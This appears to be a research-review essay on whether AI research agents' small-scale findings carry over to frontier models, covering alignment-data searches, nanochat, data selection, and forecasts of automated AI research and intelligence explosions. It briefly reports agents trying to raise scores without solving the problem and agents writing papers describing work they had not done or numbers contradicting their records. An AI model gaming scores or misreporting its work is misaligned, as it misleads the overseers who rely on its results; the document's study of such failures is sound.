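For two behaviors, the team used Petri to audit methods from different points in the agents' ranking. On prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it reads, the untreated model scored 8.7 on a scale where lower is safer. The median method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1, so the median method achieved almost all of the winner's improvement. On deception, the median method scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7. These results suggest that the agents' score separated poor methods from decent ones but was little help in identifying the best of the decent ones. The team treats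 this as an open question because it audited only four methods per behavior.

Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered a great deal. When agents working on prompt injection saw only one benchmark, their best method closed 71% of the gap on it. The same method closed only 2% on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−12%). Three more teams each worked on a single benchmark for disguised harmful requests, and their winning methods had almost no average effect on the benchmarks they hadn't seen. Model size did not change in any of these failures.

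The methods may also have reduced the models' capabilities by amounts the tests were too coarse to detect reliably. Anthropic states in its summary that the fixes did not degrade capabilities. But scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten behaviors, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These drops passed the automatic check because, with only 200 questions, it could reliably reject only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

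In both Anthropic projects, some agents also tried to raise their scores without solving the problem. The teams looked for these attempts and excluded the ones they caught.

### More layers and longer runs

Karpathy's March 2026 test is the simplest case of a pretraining gain that carried over to a larger model. An AI agent worked on nanochat, his public code for training small chat models, which has a leaderboard for the time needed to match GPT-2 on a set of benchmarks. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent tried about 700 changes to a 12-layer model in two days and found about 20 that lowered validation loss. When Karpathy applied them together to a 24-layer model, the time to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

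The jump in scale was moderate. *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) lists nanochat models as having 286 million parameters at 12 layers and 1.4 billion at 24. Excluding input embeddings, the larger model has 6.6 times as many parameters, so training it takes about 44 times the compute if both models use the same number of tokens per parameter.

A fall from 2.02 to 1.80 hours is a speed-up of 1.12 times, or an average of about 0.6% for each of the 20 changes. That total doesn't show how many of the changes helped the larger model. Determining whether the gain grew or shrank with model size would require the same measurement on the 12-layer model.

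Still, the result is more convincing than a lower loss would have been, because the agent selected changes by loss, whereas the leaderboard measures benchmark performance. The changes also sound like they should work at many sizes. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) mentions a missing scaling factor in attention and a set of embeddings that had no regularization (a penalty that limits overfitting), both of which are oversights in the original code.

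In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in another public project for training small models quickly. The time fell again, to 1.65 hours. Karpathy wrote on Hacker News that the agent had mostly tuned settings but also made architecture changes, some of which helped.

The evidence on longer training is mixed. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave agents nine goals, such as reaching a fixed loss with the smallest model or the fewest training tokens. Each candidate trained for up to ten minutes. The team then trained six of the winning programs from scratch for an hour, along with the agents' starting program.

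At 30 minutes, the six programs were well ahead of the starting program. They reached the same loss with 28.5% to 43.3% less training time, tokens or updates, depending on the goal. Four of them kept their lead for 42 to 51 minutes, or four to five times the length of the original runs, and the team doesn't report how long the other two kept theirs. By 60 minutes, the starting program had overtaken all six, reaching 0.9295 bits per byte while theirs ranged from 0.9365 to 0.9765.

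The learning rate schedule explains much of this. One program's learning rate fell to zero after about 24 minutes because the agent had designed the schedule for a short run, so its loss was 0.9647 at both 30 and 60 minutes. The test therefore doesn't show that the agents' ideas stop working in longer runs. To find out whether they do, the team would have to stretch each schedule to fit the hour and repeat the comparison.

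The same problem may have made the lead at 30 minutes look too large. Loss usually drops as the learning rate falls toward the end of training. If the starting program still had a high learning rate at 30 minutes, the comparison was between models that had nearly finished training and one that hadn't.

Chen, Ge and colleagues also collected the agents' discoveries in a library and gave it to an agent in a new search, with one hour of training per candidate. The resulting program reached 0.9112 bits per byte, compared with 0.9295 for the starting program at the same model size. Small experiments are therefore promising as a source of ideas for an agent to adapt at longer training times. But the agent could drop or rewrite any idea, so the result doesn't show how many would have worked unchanged. A search of the same length without the library would show how much the library helped.

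### Gains that disappeared or reversed

The choice of training data can matter more than the code. Meng and colleagues note that switching nanochat to the ClimbMix dataset cut the time to match GPT-2 by about 27%, well over twice the saving from the 20 changes that Karpathy's agent found. They built AutoData to search for better ways to choose documents from that dataset. An agent writes a selection rule, trains a 125-million-parameter model on the documents it picks, and uses the result to write the next rule.

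After 1,200 candidate rules, the team kept two, one with the best validation loss and one with the best benchmark scores. They then trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on each selection, which takes about 240 times the compute of the small runs. Compared with documents chosen at random from ClimbMix, the two rules lowered the loss by the following amounts, in bits per byte:

| Parameters | Rule chosen by loss | Rule chosen by benchmarks |
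|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.0009 | −0.0045 |
| 286 million | 0.0004 | 0.0003 |
| 537 million | 0.0004 | 0.0015 |
| 897 million | −0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| 1.3 billion | −0.0010 | −0.0009 |

Meng and colleagues' report that AutoData had the lowest loss at every size up to 897 million parameters holds only if one picks the better of the two rules at each size. The rule that won on the small model was slightly worse than random selection at 897 million parameters, and the rule that did best at that size had looked clearly worse than random selection on the small model. At 1.3 billion parameters, neither rule had a lower loss than random selection. The second rule had the highest average benchmark score at that size, 0.273 against 0.261 for random selection, but the difference was not statistically significant.

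These advantages were tiny from the start, partly because NVIDIA had already filtered ClimbMix heavily. When the differences were larger, the small model's ranking was reliable. Random selection came first, followed by three published selection methods, in the same order at all five sizes. As in the Petri audits, the proxy could be used to rule out clearly worse options but not to choose between similar ones.

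Some choices do more than lose their value. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, had one agent design an image classifier over about ten weeks and a hundred experiments. It started with a 5.8-million-parameter model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and moved to a 22-million-parameter model on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Three choices that had been right in the first setting were wrong in the second:

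- Mixup trains the model on blends of two images. Turning it off raised accuracy by 0.68 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but turning it on raised accuracy by 0.77 points on CIFAR-100.
- Drop-path randomly skips parts of the network during training. Removing it gained 0.46 points on CIFAR-10 and lost 0.60 on CIFAR-100.
- Label smoothing trains the model to be slightly less certain of the correct class. It cost 0.13 points on CIFAR-10 and gained 0.30 on CIFAR-100.

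All three are ways to limit overfitting. A small model with plenty of examples per class may hardly overfit, so these methods only hinder it, while a larger model with fewer examples per class may need them. But the model and the dataset changed together, so we can't tell which caused the reversals. The agent also did not measure how much accuracy varies between random seeds, and the differences for label smoothing are small enough to be due to chance.

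The agent carried its old settings into the new phase without noticing the problem, and retested them only after the researchers told it to retune. When the project moved to ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the agent tried 18 further changes and kept two, compared with about a third in the earlier phases. Those two changes raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%.

A related experiment improved the research agent instead of the model it trains. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), a system repeatedly rewrote an agent's harness, the software that surrounds a language model and organizes its work. To save money, it tested each version on a cheap model, Gemini 3 Flash. On ALE-Bench, a set of hard optimization problems, the final harness also helped two stronger models. Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the final harness, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored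 1,796 with the original one. On MLE-Bench, which consists of machine learning competitions, the gains were smaller, and Fable 5's was within one standard error of zero. Stronger models may already do some of what the new harness was designed to make a weaker model do.

### Searching on the target itself

Anthropic's August report also includes a trial run directly on a frontier model, without a small-scale proxy. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 datasets on the checkpoint. The best one, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released model.

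This result shows that a company can sometimes skip the small model when each trial is a short round of post-training. It doesn't show that findings from small models carry over to larger ones, because the agent's findings didn't come from a small model. The agent selected datasets by the same Petri score that the report uses as its result, so the winner's curse has probably made the 65% a little too high. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also did not test whether the improvement would last through the extensive reinforcement learning that frontier models often go through.

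For some problems, the proxy and the target are inherently the same. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a particular chip. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI agents can do, lists faster GPU kernels from two systems, AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover, among the evidence that AI is contributing to AI research. An agent can time a kernel on the same chip and with the same matrix sizes that the large run will use. If the new kernel is faster and its output is correct, it will be faster in the large run too.

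A forecaster still has to convert a kernel's speedup into time saved on the whole training run. If a kernel accounts for 10% of training time and the agent makes it 25% faster, the kernel takes 20% less time and the whole run takes only 2% less. But this calculation requires only the kernel's share of training time and its speedup, both of which can be measured without extrapolating across model sizes.

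An agent can also work during the target run itself, which removes the transfer step. In *Reactive Optimizers*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2026) had an agent watch a model train and rewrite the optimizer's code during the run. On image and language tasks for which nobody had tuned a recipe, it matched or beat the best standard one. But the agent can't try hundreds of versions of a run that happens only once, and its mistakes affect the real model, so a company would need a lot of confidence in the agent before using it on a frontier run.

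### Comparing the cases

| Problem | Search setting | Target setting | Size of jump | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong supervision, best method | Chat preferences, 4 billion parameters | Math and code, same models | New tasks only | PGR of 0.94 and 0.47, from 0.97 |
| Weak-to-strong supervision, one method | Chat preferences, 4 billion parameters | Claude Sonnet 4, production data | Undisclosed model size, new data | No significant gain |
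| Ten unwanted behaviors | 2 to 7 billion parameters | Larger open models | 1.8 to 4.7 times the parameters | Improvement on all ten |
| nanochat training code | 12 layers | 24 layers | About 5 times the parameters, 44 times the compute | 11% less training time |
| Efficient training programs | 10-minute runs | 60-minute runs | 6 times the training time | Lead for 42 to 51 minutes, then behind |
| Document selection | 125 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters | 11 times the parameters, 240 times the compute | No advantage in loss |
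| Image classifier settings | 5.8 million parameters, CIFAR-10 | 22 million parameters, CIFAR-100 | 4 times the parameters, new dataset | Three choices reversed |
| Opus 4.8 alignment data | The checkpoint itself | The same checkpoint | None | 65% of the gap closed |
| GPU kernels | The target chip | The same chip | None | The full measured speed-up |

The size of the jump in scale doesn't predict the results very well. Karpathy's changes held up at about 44 times the compute, while the Arena programs fell behind when trained for only six times as long. The type of change seems to matter more. Fixes for plain mistakes in the training code carried over. A schedule designed for ten-minute runs failed in hour-long ones, the results for settings that limit overfitting reversed when the amount of overfitting had probably changed, and a method that relied on the model's initial preferences failed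 when those were weak. In each failure, someone who knew how the method worked could have named the condition it depended on and checked it before scaling up. But this pattern comes from a handful of cases and is easier to see in hindsight.

Most of the changes are also refinements of known methods, which may carry over to larger scales differently from new methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to match a recent human invention that the agents had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the invention's gain.

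The projects differed as much in their held-out testing as in how far they scaled up. The project on unwanted behaviors tested most thoroughly, using several benchmarks during the search, a withheld one afterward, and audits in a different format. It also had the most consistent success. Its searches that used a single benchmark failed, which is consistent with the broader testing having helped. But the project also made one of the smallest jumps in model size, so we can't attribute all of its success to the testing.

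A forecaster can't estimate from these cases what share of small-scale findings hold up at larger scale. Most of the teams scaled up only their best findings, often combined, so there are few separate results. Measuring how well small-scale tests predict large-scale results would also require large-scale results for the rejected candidates. Publication bias may also hide some failures, and some teams never test at larger scale. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026), for example, presents reinforcement learning algorithms that agents discovered and leaves validation across scales to future work.

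None of the cases approaches the scale of frontier pretraining. The two trials on Claude models involved later stages of training, and one of them ran its search directly on the target. The largest pretraining targets were the 24-layer nanochat models. An early run of that size took 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is about 12 million times as much. AI companies may well have tested agents' findings in much larger pretraining runs, but forecasters who rely on these published cases have to extrapolate across that gap in compute.

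## How proxy results enter forecasts of automated AI research

Forecasters usually start from tests of how well AI systems do research, rather than from a list of small-scale wins. They then estimate how much those systems will speed up work at an AI company, and how much the extra work will improve frontier models. Small experiments enter this calculation at the first and last steps. Most tests of research skill consist of them, and they supply many of the findings that are supposed to improve the largest models.

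### What tests of research skill measure

RE-Bench, one of the best-known tests, has seven machine learning engineering problems. A program scores each solution, and human experts work on the same problems under time limits. A run can use eight H100s for 8 to 32 hours, which is a lot of compute for a benchmark but at most about a millionth of the H100-hours that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes several later benchmarks with the same basic design, including MLE-Bench, PostTrainBench and MLS-Bench. In MLS-Bench, the agent has to improve known methods but may edit only certain parts of the code. Automatic scoring makes these tests objective and easy to repeat, but it leaves out the parts of research that nobody has a score for, such as choosing hypotheses or recognizing that an approach has failed.

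*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested more of the research process. The team took five papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025, removed each paper's new method from its code, and asked agents to beat the older methods that remained. An agent running GPT-5 beat them in 1 of 15 runs, by 11.5%, and on average produced valid results for only 26.5% of the sub-tasks. In one run it also beat the human researchers' solution. Agents running Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable. These results are from February 2026, so they are a poor guide to current models. The benchmark also can't show whether an agent is good at research that needs scale, because it includes only papers whose experiments could run on at most one GPU with modest memory.

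Kirgis and colleagues used a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors graded the result as if reviewing it for a conference. They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in data that make a model unreliable. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each, with $3,000 of model use and additional money for GPUs. The original authors rejected both of the agent's papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

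The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of GPU-hours of experiments, with almost no help. Their judgment was much worse, partly because they trusted small experiments too much. They began with ideas similar to the authors' early approaches, then dropped them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

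The sample is only five runs. Two were pilots, and one was a check with GPT-5.6 Sol that failed in much the same ways. The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development needs open-ended research and how much consists of pursuing a well-defined score.

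They plan to repeat the test with newer models, including Claude Fable 5. The closest recent result comes from other sciences. *Into the Unknown* (October 2026) tested nine frontier agents, each of which wrote 15 follow-ups to scientific papers in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions the scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

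Agents do much better when there is a clear score. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models generally beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours to work on an optimization problem. But an early lead may not last. In a METR study that the paper summarizes, an agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model. It found its first improvements cheaply, then stopped making much progress after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, but their returns diminished much more slowly. The agent's result comes from a single run, but it suggests that forecasters shouldn't extrapolate from an agent's early gains.

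### Following one forecast from scores to superintelligence

The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI systems take over coding and then AI research, and reach superintelligence in 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median estimates were later. The group behind it, the AI Futures Project, has since built a quantitative model and revised its forecasts several times.

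The original model used METR's time horizon to estimate when AI would reach a milestone called Automated Coder, at which a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The time horizon is the length of the software tasks that an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 because new models had scored well and he had lowered the horizon he thought was necessary from three years of work to one, at an 80% success rate.

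By then, METR was running out of tasks that were long enough. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A year of work is about 2,000 hours, so the forecast had to extrapolate a long way from an uncertain starting point. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses" and that perhaps no finite horizon corresponded to the milestone. They added two other measures, the revenue of AI companies and how much AI speeds up software engineers.

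A forecast of this kind assumes that results carry over to the frontier at four points:

1. Success on test tasks has to carry over to engineering at a frontier company, where the goals are less clear.
2. Better coding has to lead to better research. A company that can run ten times as many experiments still has to choose good ones, a skill that the group calls research taste.
3. Improvements found in small experiments have to work in the next large model. Counting software progress as effective compute hides this step.
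4. Higher scores for the large model have to mean that it is more useful, including for the next round of research.

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, a post on the forum LessWrong, turns the last two steps into separate variables. In this variant of the group's model, "transfer" is the share of a small-scale gain that remains at large scale, and "validity" is how well the measured gain reflects real value. AI systems improve at judging both. If they improve equally fast, at 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, the model predicts AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything in June 2027. If their judgment of validity improves by only 0.5 standard deviations, the date moves to February 2029.

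The 0.5 is an assumption, so the 20-month delay shows how sensitive the forecast is to that value and is not a prediction. The fast rate for transfer is also an assumption. ronbodkin argues that AI can learn to judge transfer because a company can compare small-scale results with large-scale ones. This feedback is limited because each example requires a large run, and companies seldom try ideas at large scale that failed on the small model. Judging transfer may therefore be harder to learn than the forecast's fast rate implies.

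### What changed in November 2026

In November, the AI Futures Project adopted a different kind of evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that the models were improving roughly twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

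Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of the group's August forecasts gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Using several methods, they now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. A simple extrapolation of research taste gives July or September 2027, and an extrapolation of engineers' self-reported speed-ups gives mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the simulated futures that match a 1.7-fold speed-up.

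METR's evidence largely avoids the third assumption for past progress because it comes from finished models, so small-scale ideas that failed in larger runs have already lowered the measured rate. A forecaster who starts from that rate and then subtracts for failed transfer would count it twice. The extrapolation still assumes that transfer won't get worse as AI systems produce more of the ideas and the easy ones run out.

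The measurement is uncertain. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the conclusions still depend on the fourth assumption. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which makes the conclusions hard for others to check.

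The group's own comparisons with *AI 2027* give different results depending on the measure. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which the group later revised to 75%. The group reads METR's report as showing that the speed-up due to AI is now five months ahead of the scenario.

### Labor and compute as inputs to research

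Economists approach the question with a production function, a formula that relates output to inputs. Here the inputs are research labor, from people or AI systems, and compute for experiments. In a "software-only" intelligence explosion, better algorithms provide more AI labor, which finds still better algorithms, while hardware stays fixed. Whether this can happen depends heavily on how well labor can replace compute.

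Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. With K for research compute, L for labor and γ for the weight on compute, research effort is:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits the total. (At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).) Suppose the two inputs have equal weight, each starts at 1, and compute never increases. As AI multiplies the labor, research effort becomes:

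| Labor | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 times | 266 | 32 | 2.00 |

If σ is 0.5, adding labor can at most double research effort. An explosion could then happen only if ideas became easier to find so quickly that a fixed number of human researchers could cause one without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion is possible, but whether it happens still depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

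### When compute means experiments near frontier size

This formula treats a unit of research compute as equally useful however large the frontier models are. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

E = x × (research compute / training compute)

The factor x measures how far researchers can extrapolate. If they can learn what they need from experiments that each use a thousandth of the frontier run's compute, x is 1,000. If they had as much compute for research as for the training run, they could then run 1,000 useful experiments instead of one at full scale.

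The growth model therefore accounts for the reliability of small-scale proxies through x. If experiments of a fixed size remain useful however large the frontier run becomes, x rises in proportion to training compute. Training compute then cancels out, and the second version reduces to the first. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the frontier run, x stays constant. Suppose training compute grows 1,000-fold and research compute grows 100-fold. A company can then run 100 times as many useful experiments if their size stays fixed, about three times as many if their size grows with the square root of training compute, and a tenth as many if their size grows in proportion to training compute.

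Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded as compute became cheaper relative to researchers' wages. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. In the first version, σ is 2.58, so labor and compute are strong substitutes. In the second, it is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make labor and near-frontier experiments perfect complements. The same data therefore support an intelligence explosion or nearly rule it out, depending on how compute is defined.

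The difference comes from how compute is priced. Compute became much cheaper per unit, and companies bought far more of it for each employee, which looks like substitution of compute for labor. But frontier runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies that kept paying for these experiments appear to have needed them.

The second estimate is especially weak because Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this effectively assumes a constant number of near-frontier experiments. But Denain and Wu later estimated that OpenAI spent over nine times as much on other research compute as on final runs that year. Being wrong by the same factor every year would matter little, but if the true ratio changed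 over time, the result could reverse. Some newer models leave out limits on experimental compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) studies only when AI labor can replace human labor, and expressly does not describe when a lack of experimental compute would prevent an explosion.

### Did near-frontier experiments become scarcer?

Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer experiments near frontier size than it could ten years ago. Tom Davidson points out that progress didn't slow as these experiments became rarer, which also counts against this bottleneck.

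One answer is that AI companies enlarged their experiments along with their training runs. If a company spends half as much compute on experiments as on its final run, and each experiment takes 0.1% of the final run's compute, it can run 500 experiments whether the final run costs $1 million or $100 million. The worldwide number of experiments may still have fallen because fewer organizations can afford them, and these organizations share less of what they learn, but no company would have had to run fewer.

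Davidson suspects that companies' largest runs did grow faster than their total compute, but isn't confident of it. According to Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI's other research compute in 2024 would have been enough for about 9,400 experiments, each using 0.1% of the compute of its final runs, if OpenAI had used it for nothing else. So experiments of that size probably weren't scarce at OpenAI. Settling the dispute would require the same figure for earlier years and evidence on whether experiments at 0.1% are large enough.

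History also counts against a strict bottleneck in the first version of the model. Compute for AI experiments has grown by around eight orders of magnitude since 2012, while research labor has grown by perhaps three or four. If the two were strong complements, one of them should have become nearly worthless, yet companies still pay heavily for both. Davidson finds this argument convincing for raw compute. It is weaker against the near-frontier version, because the number of near-frontier experiments has changed far less than the amount of compute.

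### A model in which gains depend on scale

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or hardware. In their main model, this happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

return to research × effect of capabilities on research effort × effect of algorithms on capabilities > 1

Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. They estimate the return to research at about 1. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate the effect of algorithms at 6.5. Acceleration then requires each extra ECI point to increase research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up after the index had risen about 16 points, which works out to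 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high but the gain per point is increasing.

The figure of 6.5 comes from how ECI rises with training compute. Using it for algorithms assumes that a better algorithm is equivalent to more compute. If AI researchers' improvements kept only half their value in the next frontier model, the figure would fall to 3.25 and the threshold would rise to about 31%.

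An appendix explores what happens if the assumption is wrong. The usual model sets capabilities equal to algorithmic efficiency times training compute, C = A × T. The alternative is:

C = min(A, T) × T

In the alternative model, an algorithm helps only if there is enough compute to take advantage of it. Suppose A is 50 and T is 100, in suitable units, so that C is 5,000. If automated researchers raise A to 100, C doubles to 10,000 in both models. If they raise A to 1,000, C rises to 100,000 in the usual model but stays at 10,000 in the alternative until the company gets more compute.

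Under the same formula, a small proxy can miss a valuable idea. An idea that raises A from 50 to 100 doubles C when T is 100, but when T is 10 it leaves C at 100 and appears to do nothing.

The formula is a deliberately extreme case, and Cunningham and colleagues give a reason it might not limit an explosion. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they kept scaling up their runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers would look for algorithms that use their existing compute better. A fixed target scale would also make proxies easier to check, because the frontier would stop moving away from the models researchers had tested them on.

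They also distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. AI could keep getting better at optimizing training code without becoming much more useful elsewhere.

### Why a six-week training delay might cost only two or three days

In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying its next pretraining run by six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median resulting delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, an estimate the group thinks is slightly too low.

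The estimate of two to three days is only 5 to 7% of the six-week delay because it assumes that nearly all research progress continues while the large run waits. That is reasonable if researchers can learn most of what they need from smaller experiments and existing models. A later start may also let the company include newer improvements in the run. But if some ideas can be confirmed only in the large run, the delay holds them up for the full six weeks. The short estimate therefore depends partly on how well smaller experiments substitute for the next frontier run.

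The group expects more from waiting before using a new model for research. It estimates that waiting 14 days with every new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's latest forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. These delays are modest because researchers can keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly less capable.

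### Turning 20 small wins into a frontier gain

A forecaster who does start from small-scale wins can make the assumptions explicit. Suppose an automated researcher finds n improvements, each with a compute-equivalent gain of g on the proxy. Gains multiply, so it is easier to add their logarithms:

ln(frontier gain) = n × s × k × v × ln(g)

Here s is the share of wins that transfer, k is the share of each win's logarithmic gain that remains at frontier scale, and v is the share of the total logarithmic gain left after accounting for overlap between wins. In an invented example, the loop finds 20 wins, each a gain of 1.05 times. If all of them transfer in full and none overlap, the frontier gain is 2.65 times. If 60% transfer, each keeps 70% of its logarithmic gain, and overlap leaves 75% of the total, the frontier gain is 1.36 times.

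To express this as time, we can use the estimate that algorithms made pretraining about three times as efficient each year, which Cunningham and colleagues also use. The table starts with those two cases and then changes some of the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Frontier gain | Months of past progress |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 wins transfer in full, with no overlap | 2.65 | 10.7 |
| 12 transfer, keep 70%, and overlap leaves 75% | 1.36 | 3.4 |
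| As above, but the other eight each multiply the total by 0.99 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 12 transfer, but two of them grow to a gain of 1.5 each | 2.37 | 9.4 |
| As above, plus one idea that the proxy rejected, worth 2.0 at the frontier | 3.99 | 15.1 |

The simple forecast of 2.65 is almost twice the gain in the second row, but only two thirds of the gain in the last. The last two rows include scale-complementary ideas, whose gains grow with compute, so a forecast based on proxy scores undervalues them. In this example, three such ideas, two among the 20 wins and one that was rejected, outweigh the losses on the other 18 wins. But the company gets the last row's extra gain only if someone tries the rejected idea on a larger model.

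The discount for overlap may be too small. When Gundlach and colleagues restored four older components together, the measured effect was only about 23% of the predicted one on a logarithmic scale. Using that figure in the second row would reduce the frontier gain from 1.36 to 1.10, which is about one month of progress. The three shares are also unlikely to be independent, because changes that fix the same weakness in a small model may all stop helping at the same size.

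## How to design proxy tasks that predict results at larger scale

A forecaster who uses 20 small-scale improvements to predict a gain at frontier scale has to guess how many will still help at that scale and how much of each improvement will remain. A lab can measure both if it designs its experiments to do so.

### Stating the target and the decision first

The lab should begin by writing down which large run the proxy stands for and what it will do with the result. "Find a better optimizer" is too vague. The lab might instead plan to replace AdamW with the new optimizer in a run of 10^23 FLOP, at 20 tokens per parameter, if the estimated compute-equivalent gain is at least 1.1 and the chance of harm is below 10%. This plan specifies the conditions that the small runs should imitate and how precise their results need to be. A lab that only wants to discard the worst half of its ideas can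 use a test that takes much less compute.

The lab should also choose its rule before it sees any results, because a large comparison produces many numbers and some will look good by chance. Stroke researchers have repeatedly been misled this way. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* (Bath, Howard and Hacke, 2025) describes five treatments that failed in a large trial but seemed to help one group of patients. Each was tested again in that group, and none of the second trials reported a benefit. In the first trial of one of them, the drug piracetam, researchers had planned to look separately at patients treated within six hours, and found no benefit. When they moved the cutoff to seven hours, they saw a hint of one. The second trial stopped early because success looked unlikely, and its results were never published.

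Another of the five trials divided its patients in 15 ways. If a treatment has no effect and the 15 tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95^15, or 54%. An AI company faces the same odds when a new architecture fails overall but wins on one of 15 benchmarks, so it should treat that win as an idea for a new experiment.

### Comparing both methods at several scales

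The baseline and the candidate need equal tuning, with the same number of hyperparameter settings tried over equally wide ranges. Small models may need hundreds of tries. At the largest sizes, the lab can predict the settings from smaller models, then test both methods at half and double the predicted learning rate. If either method improves noticeably, the comparison isn't fair yet.

The lab then runs both methods up a scaling ladder. Each rung needs a complete run with a learning rate schedule of the right length. At each rung the lab calculates f(C), the compute-equivalent gain at that amount of compute. It then fits a line to log gain against log compute.

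The slope of that line can matter more than any single gain. Suppose idea A has gains of 1.30, 1.25, 1.20 and 1.15 on four rungs, each ten times larger than the last, while idea B has gains of 1.00, 1.05, 1.10 and 1.15. A lab that looked only at the smallest rung would keep A and drop B, while one that looked only at the largest would rate them equal. If both trends continue for two more rungs, A's gain will be about 1.06 and B's about 1.26.

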